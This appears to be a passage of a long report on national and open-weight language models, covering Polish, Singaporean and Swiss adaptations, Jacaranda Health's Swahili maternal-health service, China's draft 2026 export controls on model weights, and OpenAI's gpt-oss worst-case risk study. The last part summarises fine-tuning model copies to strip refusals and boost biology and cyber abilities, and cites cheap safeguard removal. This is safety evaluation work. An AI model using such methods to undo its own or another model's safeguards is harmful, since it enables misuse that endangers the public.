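Some foreign habits remain after every stage of adaptation. Early versions of PLLuM, for example, switched between Polish and English punctuation in emails. Better instruction examples removed many such habits, but preference training brought some back because annotators had chosen among answers written by models trained mostly on English. SEA-LION v4.8 relies even more on Nvidia's models. A larger Nemotron model graded its answers during training, and at the end the team merged SEA-LION's weights with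 those of Nvidia's own chat models.

Political slant is harder to detect than punctuation errors. William Tjhi of AI Singapore says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that language models reflect the worldviews of "the West Coast and China". Continued pretraining on regional text may dilute such a slant, but SEA-HELM does not show whether it does, because none of its eight categories measures political bias. A good score therefore does not indicate how a Qwen-based SEA-LION handles subjects that Chinese developers have to censor. Apertus has biases too, but outsiders can search its training data for the causes. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said the organization built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus because it knows what is in the training data, and conceded that avoiding some data reduces performance.

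A base model's licence terms also carry over to models built on it. Meta requires anyone who releases a model adapted from Llama 3.1 to start its name with "Llama", and Poland's ministry complies by using the name "Llama-PLLuM". The Mistral models that Poland also used came under Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement. Consensus Drift finds that most projects built on an existing base release their models under the base's licence.

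### Whether this is independence

Supporters of national models mostly want control over data and how the models are run. Kocoń and colleagues object that Poland had depended on expensive closed APIs that it could not audit or customise. Data-protection rules prevented their own project from sending answers to OpenAI's models for grading, so they used Llama. An official in Ticino similarly argued in EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* that a public administration should use software trained on data released for that purpose.

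Critics reply that a state which adapts Llama or Qwen has only exchanged one foreign supplier for another. Pęzik and colleagues, who worked on PLLuM, warn of "long-term over-dependence on existing LLMs" if national teams never learn to build their own training data. Consensus Drift raised the concern that Meta and Alibaba were both becoming less willing to release weights. Meta has since partly resumed releasing them, but China's draft export controls of October 2026 could limit future Chinese releases. Critics also point to reliance on foreign chips, which affects all three countries, and on foreign clouds. The cloud objection has little force against Poland's chatbot or Ticino's translator, because both run on machines that the authorities control.

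These arguments concern different parts of dependence, and the three countries differ most on the last.

| Part of dependence | Singapore | Poland | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone with a copy can keep running it | The state runs the chatbot itself | Ticino runs it on its own premises |
| Price | Free weights, but costly tokenization for Tamil, Khmer and Lao | Own machines; small models keep costs down | Own machines, plus the full cost of training |
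| Terms and behaviour | Licence and slant vary with the base | Own safety training; Meta's licence on some models | Own licence, with data and code open to inspection |
| Data exposure | Depends on who runs the model | Low: self-managed, with personal details removed | Low where the user runs it locally |
| Supply of new models | Foreign, from several competing developers | Foreign, mainly Meta and Mistral | Domestic; version 2.0 planned for 2027 |

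Reliance on Nvidia belongs mostly in the last row. If Washington stopped selling chips to Switzerland, Alps would keep working and Ticino could go on translating, but the Swiss would have to train Apertus 2.0 and its successors on ageing machines. A halt to open releases would hurt Poland more than a halt to chip sales, because its clusters are large enough to adapt models but it does not have enough Polish text to train a good one from scratch.

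How much that would matter depends on the task. Poland's chatbot takes its facts from official documents, which the ministry can update without changing the model, so an old PLLuM could serve for years. A ministry that wanted agents to carry out long tasks would need new models much sooner. Apertus could not yet meet that need, since Artificialy finds it behind other open-weight models at this kind of work.

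Of the three countries, Singapore is best protected against losing any one supplier. It moved from Qwen and Gemma to Nemotron within four months in 2026, although Nemotron's tokenizer is worse for some languages. Poland could make a similar change because its corpus, instructions and tests work with any base model.

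## Jacaranda Health in Kenya: an open model adapted for Swahili-speaking mothers

A small organisation can adapt an open-weight model much as Poland or Singapore did. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, trained Meta's Llama to answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Swahili, and its text-message service now receives about 15,000 questions a day. Jacaranda had good reasons to avoid closed models in 2023, but most of them have weakened because closed models have become cheap and apparently quite good in African languages. The clearest remaining advantage of using an open model is that nobody else can change or withdraw it.

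### How the service works

The service, PROMPTS, started as appointment reminders. Mothers wrote back with questions, and Jacaranda hired nurses to answer them. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties now use it, and it has about 700,000 users a year. It is free for users and works on any phone. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (2020), a trial of an early version, found that more than half of users had phones without internet access.

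Jacaranda Health's SMS service had reached 4.4 million mothers across Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania by November (Williams, 2026). Most of these mothers are Kenyan. Ghana had about 27,000 users, and the March launch in the Nigerian state of Kano aimed to reach 25,000 (eHealth Africa, 2026).

Software first rates each message's urgency. It flags about 7% as possible emergencies, which go straight to a nurse who can read the mother's earlier questions and call her. The language model answers most of the others, and nurses answer those where its confidence is low. In Kenya, the model handles English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. Jacaranda has built other versions for Twi and Hausa speakers.

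### From Llama to Gemma

Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide* explains that replies were originally pre-written. In October 2023 Jacaranda introduced UlizaLlama ("AskLlama"), which it made by training Llama 2 on Swahili and then on maternal health. It added Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu in July 2024, according to Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* (2024). The team continued pretraining Llama 3 separately for each language, merged the resulting models and fine-tuned the merged model. It published these general models for others to use. Jacaranda trained UlizaMama, the version used in PROMPTS, on more than a million health questions and answers.

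PROMPTS has apparently since switched from Llama to Google's Gemma. Jacaranda's competition entry on MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* page lists Gemma as the base model but gives no reason for the change. The Standard's *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems* reports that Google's charitable arm had earlier granted Jacaranda $1.4 million and that Google employees had worked on its Swahili model. Jacaranda could switch because it owned the questions and answers needed to train another model.

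### Nurses and errors

In 2024 staff reviewed and edited the model's answers before sending them. Jacaranda's co-director, Sathy Rajasekharan, says in Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025) that the organization allowed more automatic replies once it was confident the model did at least as well as a person. A team of 18 nurses now audits answers and handles difficult questions around the clock. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, a paper on UlizaMama, also describes an automated auditor that checks the quality of replies.

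At 15,000 questions a day, the 7% flagged as urgent come to 1,050, or 58 per nurse if all 18 nurses worked every day. They could not also answer thousands of questions about diet, so the service needs some automation at this scale.

The most dangerous error the software can make is to treat an urgent message as routine. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, told the Rockefeller Foundation that the model classified questions by type and urgency with 90 to 93% accuracy. At today's volume, it would misclassify 1,050 to 1,500 messages a day. Many of these errors are probably harmless, such as filing a question about avocados under the wrong topic. But a health ministry most needs to know how many emergencies the system misses, and a combined accuracy figure doesn't show that.

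### What the trial measured

The best evaluation of PROMPTS predates its language model. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 40 health facilities either to offer PROMPTS or not, and followed 6,139 women between November 2021 and August 2022. Outcomes improved in five of the six areas measured, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Women offered PROMPTS could name 2.04 signs of labour on average, compared with 1.81 in the other group. 22% of them arrived at a facility less than two hours before giving birth, compared with 25% in the other group.

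The sixth area was whether women sought care after noticing a danger sign, such as heavy bleeding. Getting them to do so is probably the most direct way for the service to save lives, but the trial found no significant effect. The trial was too small to detect effects on health itself, and women reported all the outcomes themselves.

During the trial, automated replies already handled about 86% of questions. AWS (2025), whose cloud Jacaranda uses, said the AI could answer 70%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they are no evidence that the language model reduced the nurses' share of the work. The model may instead have improved the answers, but it would take a new trial to show this.

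Later figures are weaker evidence, although they look more impressive. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* reports that 88% of users said they had attended at least four antenatal visits, compared with 57% of pregnant women nationally. PROMPTS recruits women at clinics, so its users were already more likely to attend. The foundation, which funds Jacaranda, says that the evidence "lags behind" and that Jacaranda must make a stronger case that it reduces deaths.

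### Whether a closed model would do as well

Language was the strongest argument for adapting Llama. When a pregnant woman in Kenya writes "my baby is not playing", she means that the baby has stopped moving. Rajasekharan says that a model without local training often treats this as a question about a newborn's development. About 60% of users prefer Swahili, according to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, and many mix it with English.

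Closed models have improved in African languages since 2023. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and tested five models on a sample of them. The closed models Gemini-2 and GPT-4o scored best, ahead of two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and the medically specialised Meditron-70B. Answers in Kinyarwanda, which has far fewer speakers than Swahili, were only slightly worse than those in English. All five models are now old, and today's closed models are probably better.

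That study did not include a model adapted to the local language, as Jacaranda's is. A Nigerian study, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), included adapted models but no closed one. In it, doctors compared the non-profit HelpMum's adapted versions of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's original, without knowing which was which. A health service choosing between an adapted open model and a closed one today would have to run its own comparison, with questions like the one about the baby not playing.

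Cost does not clearly favour either choice. Suppose that each question needs 1,500 input tokens, including instructions and the mother's history, and 200 output tokens. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

cost per question = 1,500 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 + 200 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.005

15,000 questions × 365 days × $0.005 ≈ $27,000 a year

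Renting one H100 chip, which is ample for an 8-billion-parameter model, would cost about $30,000 a year at the rate used above for Kimi K3. Either sum is less than 2% of the cost of the service. Williams reports a lifetime cost of about $2.50 per mother, or $1.75 million for 700,000 mothers, so most of the money must go on other things, such as text messages, enrolment and nurses. Jacaranda's real computing bill may be higher than this estimate, since Mulago lists computing among the costs it hoped to cut to bring the total down to $1.50 in 2026.

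An open model can also be expensive. TechCabal's *Kenyan AI startup bets on local dialects as proof gap remains* reports that one company expects its own hosted model to cost about $0.20 per query, 40 times the estimate above. At that price, Jacaranda would spend $1.1 million a year answering questions.

PROMPTS already runs on Amazon's cloud, so using a closed model through Amazon's Bedrock service might not expose mothers' messages any further. This weakens Jacaranda's argument, made in a 2024 post, that teams running UlizaLlama on their own servers keep complete control of their data, unlike those using ChatGPT.

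Control over updates is a better reason to use an open model. In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than a hundred questions in six months, many of them repeats. The model's confidence had been too low for it to answer, and the nurses were slow to reply. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics, and response times fell. It could have made a similar change to a closed model that allowed fine-tuning, but the developer could later have retired that model, and Jacaranda would have had to test a replacement on medical questions in several languages. With open weights, Jacaranda decides when to switch models and do that testing.

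Many of the system's faults are unrelated to whose model it uses. In Ghana, response times rose from under 2 seconds to 45 seconds over a month because the software kept retrying records that lacked a pregnancy status. Only about 5% of Ghanaian users had such records, but the retries slowed the service for everyone.

Jacaranda depends more on its donors than on the model's developer. Kenyan counties pay about 10% of the cost, and philanthropy pays the rest. If Google stopped releasing Gemma models, Jacaranda could keep answering mothers with its current model for years, but it could not do so for long without donors.

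### Who has the computers

A Kenyan mother needs only a basic phone because the model runs in a data centre, but few poor countries have data centres with suitable chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs, the usual chips for running AI models. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and all other countries together had 52. Training is even more concentrated, with about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States alone.

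Funding is also scarce. Mateen (2026) notes in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that Africa's start-ups together raised about $4 billion in venture funding in 2025, while a single AI company in San Francisco raised ten times as much. An African health organisation can pay to adapt a small model but cannot realistically train a competitive one from scratch.

Some developers run models on phones instead of in data centres. These models need no connection, and a rural clinic can keep a phone charged more easily than it can keep a server running. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes such an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* quotes the developer of another phone model, Swahili Gemma 1B, as saying that each query costs close to nothing. That model's billion parameters would take up half a gigabyte at 4 bits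 each.

More capable models need more memory than many phones have. When the same company tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, offline in rural Uganda, most health workers' phones could not run it, according to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural Uganda*. The company is now trying to shrink the model to fit phones with 4 gigabytes of memory. For most of Jacaranda's users, who may have no smartphone, text messages and a distant server will remain more practical for some time. Jacaranda also plans a Swahili telephone service for women who cannot read, using Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI.

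### The argument of *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights would hurt poorer countries most and might not make anyone safer. These countries cannot train their own models, so without open ones they would have to send their data to foreign providers. Some users would turn to unapproved tools or to suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody could monitor them. Gomes accepts that restrictions may be justified for extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to imposing them without offering an alternative.

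The first half of this argument fits Jacaranda fairly well. Without Llama and Gemma, it would have needed a closed model and risked losing access, a risk that Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June. But using open weights removed its dependence on only one kind of foreign supplier, since it still rents Amazon's computers. It also would have been unaffected by a restriction on the most capable open models, because it needs only a modest one.

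Gomes has much less evidence that restrictions drive people to riskier tools. The examples are a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither involves a restriction on open weights. Buyers must obtain chips one by one, whereas a single leaked copy of a model can serve everyone. Employees who use a banned chatbot may well be using a closed model. Gomes also gives no figures on whether people in poorer countries use open or Chinese models more than people in rich ones do, which would help to show which models they might turn to.

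Instead of restrictions, Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips, overseen by an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would record large training runs and regularly report their compliance with the rules. A chip that failed to report would lose some of its capabilities. Someone abroad could then limit a Nairobi hospital's system again, a danger that open weights had removed. Gomes recognises this problem and would require several parties to agree before anyone could limit a chip, but poorer countries would still have to trust the international body to treat them fairly.

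The proposed rules would also fail to catch the misuse that Gomes worries about most. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo a model's safeguards. The rule for recording training applies only above a set amount of computing, so it would not cover a run that small. Controls on data-centre chips would not cover the phones and laptops that already run small models either.

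## China's draft export controls of October 2026

Jacaranda builds on American base models, but Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor and several versions of SEA-LION rely on Chinese ones. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed that developers should need a licence to publish the weights of their strongest models, but not to sell foreigners access through an API. Open releases would get their licences almost automatically, and Chinese developers have kept publishing weights since the announcement. But if the draft becomes law, the government could stop new releases of the best Chinese models by withholding licences, and foreign users would then have to pay for API access to them.

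### How the export catalogue works

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists know-how, such as manufacturing processes and designs. The commerce and science ministries maintain it under the Foreign Trade Law. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and anyone exporting a restricted one needs a licence. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the controls generally don't cover products made with a listed technology. A factory can therefore sell solar panels abroad even if it may not sell the method for making them.

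The ministries have revised the list several times since 2001. In July 2025 they removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the battery entries as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field.

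### Which models the draft covers

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 new export-control entries in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Exports would be prohibited under 14 entries and restricted under the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

The prohibited AI technologies include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence or core government functions. The restricted ones include AI-assisted searches for software flaws, the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators, and the most capable large models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex,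 gives three tests for a large model. The draft would restrict any model that meets one of them:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, pass the size threshold, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not.

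The computing threshold matters less for Chinese open models, because most of them use only a small part of their weights for each token. The approximation used above for Apertus gives the number of training tokens a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would need to reach it:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens. A model with GLM-5.3's 40 billion active parameters would need about 417 trillion tokens to reach the computation limit. This estimate leaves out the computation used in reinforcement learning, but a developer could still produce an excellent model while staying under both fixed limits.

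The ranking test would catch such a model. K3 would have met it easily. Independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group. GLM-5.3 might also meet it, depending on which rankings the ministry accepts and whether it counts every version of a model separately. A model can also drop out of the top ten within months, and its developer could then publish it without a licence if it was under the other two limits.

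Most of the models in the earlier cases are far too small to be affected. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen is well below the first two limits and would rarely meet the third, so Airbnb could expect new models for summarising support calls even under a strict version of the rule. Cursor has more to lose, because it wants the strongest base model it can get.

The ministries exempt technology from the draft controls if it has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that this covers open models already released, so users of K3 or GLM-5.2 could keep running them.

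### Releases since the announcement

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. This includes exports already under way but not complete on 16 October. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They do not have to wait for approval, because registration is not a licence.

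The registration form suits an ordinary sale better than an open release. It has fields for the recipient, destination country and expected value, but someone who publishes weights under an open licence gives them to everyone for free. Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had nevertheless completed registration for the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available for download that week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

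Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test so far of whether the draft controls delay open-weight releases, because it is over the size threshold and Moonshot released it after the announcement. Moonshot released the weights 12 days after the API, compared with 11 days for K3 in July, when there was no duty to register. Registration therefore caused no visible delay, though a licence requirement might cause one.

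The ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked. The comment period ended on 15 November, but the ministries must adopt a final text before the controls can take effect.

### Publishing weights and selling access

Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that ranks sixth in the world. The developer wants to publish the weights and sell API access to foreigners. The ranking alone makes this a restricted model.

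The commerce ministry's spokesperson addressed most of the developer's options in questions and answers published with the draft. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and when a foreigner uses an API, the weights stay in China.

| What the developer does | Permission under the draft | What a foreign user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access by API, app or website | None | Rented access, which the developer can withdraw |
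| Publishes the weights | Licence, with automatic approval available | A copy to keep |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available | Rented access, possibly from a nearby data centre |
| Installs the unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | A private copy |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' devices | None | A copy of a weaker model |

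The developer can therefore start selling API access on the first day. It must apply before it publishes the weights, but the spokesperson said that applicants could basically export open-source releases as soon as they filed. Once the weights are public, any foreign host can run them without the Chinese government's permission.

The Chinese ministries' draft would require licenses to export model weights but would not restrict remote use. This is nearly the reverse of the American order against Fable 5, which cut off remote use.

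If the ministry takes six months to process the application, the developer earns money from its API the whole time, and its foreign customers are in the same position as customers of a closed model. The weights would also be old when released. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after the API, when the model was 64 days behind the leading closed models. If the wait had been six months instead of 12 days, it would have been about 232 days behind.

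The developer might not mind the controls. Moonshot already requires large hosts of K3 to negotiate with it, and it could charge them more if they had no other way to get the model. Even if the ministry forbade nothing, a slow or uncertain licensing process would give developers a reason to stop applying.

A shortage of chips, however, gives Chinese developers a reason to send their weights abroad. Moonshot was already short of capacity in July, and American chip controls make it hard for Chinese companies to add more. Foreign hosts have chips, but they need a model's weights to run it.

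### What Beijing says it wants

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is aimed at no particular country. Its main argument is that AI capable of writing malicious code on its own could be used against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and it wants to keep such AI from criminals and other non-state groups. The spokesperson also said that AI must always remain under human control and that other major economies have their own export controls.

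Beijing's worry about hacking is probably sincere. Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access in June, the month Washington restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says Mythos had alarmed Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a government torn between wanting to spread its models as widely as possible and worrying about the danger of the more advanced ones.

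Fear that dissidents would use open models to get round censorship was an unlikely trigger for controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, although some foreign observers expected that motive instead. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people online in China must pass several identity checks, whatever model they use, and Chinese developers build some political restrictions into the weights.

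### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

Reuters reported on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. The next day, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. *China is still mulling model controls* (Trivium China, 2026) reported that the talks were continuing two weeks later and had widened to include chip companies.

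The companies had reason to object. Alibaba uses free models to attract cloud customers, and Z.ai had just won many foreign users with GLM-5.2. The ministry says it listened to the main companies and took their needs into account, but it has not published what they said. The October draft is much milder than a ban on public release, which suggests that the companies, or officials who agreed with them, had some success. The draft also excludes APIs, which protects the part of their foreign business that brings in money.

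### Open models as foreign policy

A halt to releases would also damage a policy that has served China well. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of Chinese models leads outside developers to improve them, which attracts more users. By March, people had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that China publishes models for developers around the world to improve because it cannot match American computing power. Chinese commentators also hope that open models will reduce the chip market's dependence on Nvidia's software.

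The ministry is targeting developing countries in particular with a promise of easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. This preference can apply only to private transfers, such as installing an unpublished model for a friendly government, because a public release is available to non-members too. Tighter control over open weights would therefore give Beijing more to offer its partners.

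Lawfare compares the policy with China's earlier sales of subsidised telecoms equipment. Ethiopia let a Chinese supplier build a network that it came to depend on, and needed years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to recover some bargaining power. The comparison fits a ministry that uses a Chinese model through an API better than one that downloads the weights, because anyone can copy K3 and run it on American chips, while Ethiopia could not copy its network equipment.

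### A closing door or a narrow security rule

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign of a "potential shift" in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The ministry says that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

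Events since October support the ministry's position. Z.ai and Moonshot published weights, and MiniMax registered models it had not yet released, which it probably would not have done if it expected a ban within weeks.

Security concerns, however, explain only part of the draft. If a top-ten model is dangerous because criminals could use it to attack power grids, publishing its weights is riskier than installing it on one identified customer's servers abroad. Yet publication qualifies for automatic approval, while the installation normally needs an ordinary licence. The draft makes more sense as a way for the government to learn about important releases in advance and stop the few that worry it. The ministry could refuse a model with unusual hacking capabilities and let the rest through. It could also refuse all of them during a trade dispute, and foreign users would have no way to challenge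 the decision.

The Straits Times' account therefore seems the most accurate. Under the draft, a top Chinese developer would for the first time need the state's permission to publish its model weights, even if the ministry granted that permission readily.

### If the best Chinese models stopped coming

In August, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. An end to new Chinese releases would hold back users of these models until developers elsewhere caught up.

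Raschka's lags for 3 December, 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, give a rough idea of how long that might take. If Chinese releases had ended that day and American open models had kept their 177-day lag, they would have matched K3.1 Pro after 84 days. Until then, the best open model would not have improved. On Amazon's very long tasks there would have been no wait, since Ergo already scored higher than Kimi.

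The true cost would probably be higher. The House committees found no American open model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. American companies may also publish weights partly because Chinese rivals do, so some might stop if that competition disappeared. Meta's reversals show how quickly a company's policy on publishing weights can change.

Gradient Flow advises anyone whose product depends on a Chinese open model to have a second provider ready and to avoid software that works with only one model family. Singapore already does this. Companies that want the strongest Chinese models can also save each release on the day it appears. Even K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard disk, and companies can rent the chips to run them later.

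## OpenAI's gpt-oss: judging the risk of a release before it happens

Nobody can recall published weights, so anyone who wants to limit their misuse has to judge the danger before release. In August 2025 OpenAI became the first leading American seller of closed models to publish a worst-case study of that danger alongside its weights. OpenAI concluded that its gpt-oss models added little to what people could already do with other models. That was probably right, but the same reasoning can justify one release after another while the total risk grows, and far stronger open models have appeared since.

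### The models and the questions

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only reasoning models released under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of memory. On most public tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

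People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tested the kind of model an attacker might make. They made private copies of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or cyber security.

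They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. That budget is generous, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $7 million at the rental price used above for Kimi K3.

OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. The two answers could differ, since a model below "High" might still be the most dangerous one available for download.

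### What the tests found

The researchers compared their versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the models did better on tests of knowledge than on solving practical problems. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model tested scored above the 80th percentile of experts. None reached the median expert's score of 42% on finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. For a harder test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile among experts who took that test.

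The specially trained gpt-oss scored about a point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the trained version scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

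### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most biology tests at least one existing open model scored close to the specially trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase biological risk, and said the findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

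The answer to the second question depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with the open model DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the trained gpt-oss generally better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI judged both competitive with its own model. If OpenAI had finished before those releases, it would have had a weaker case for publishing the same model.

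The researchers gave the Chinese models no extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, which made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. Other limits could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the model had only basic tools, most tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some results were uncertain by several percentage points.

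OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight, under its own rules and against a "moving target". The reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the thresholds and could have released the model whatever they said.

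### How to work out marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of releasing a model openly and works through two examples.

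| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already allow it |
| Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Websites take down known images |
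| Added risk | No evidence by early 2024 that attackers had succeeded with open models | Clear: open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and there are known victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models on their own systems | Difficult: the models run on ordinary laptops |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

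The comparison stops people from blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway. For example, a model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus but add little risk if the same information is easy to find online. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps. Those six studies therefore could not show that open models had increased the risk, although the omissions did not prove them wrong.

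Such estimates also go out of date. The "no evidence" entry for software flaws, for example, predates Anthropic's finding that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could spot the flaws at issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

OpenAI covered only some of the steps. It described the attacker and compared models carefully, but Wallace and colleagues say they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. They did not estimate how well existing defences, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order, would work. Their study shows that gpt-oss was not much more capable than its rivals, but it does not establish that the model added little danger.

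### Small additions can accumulate

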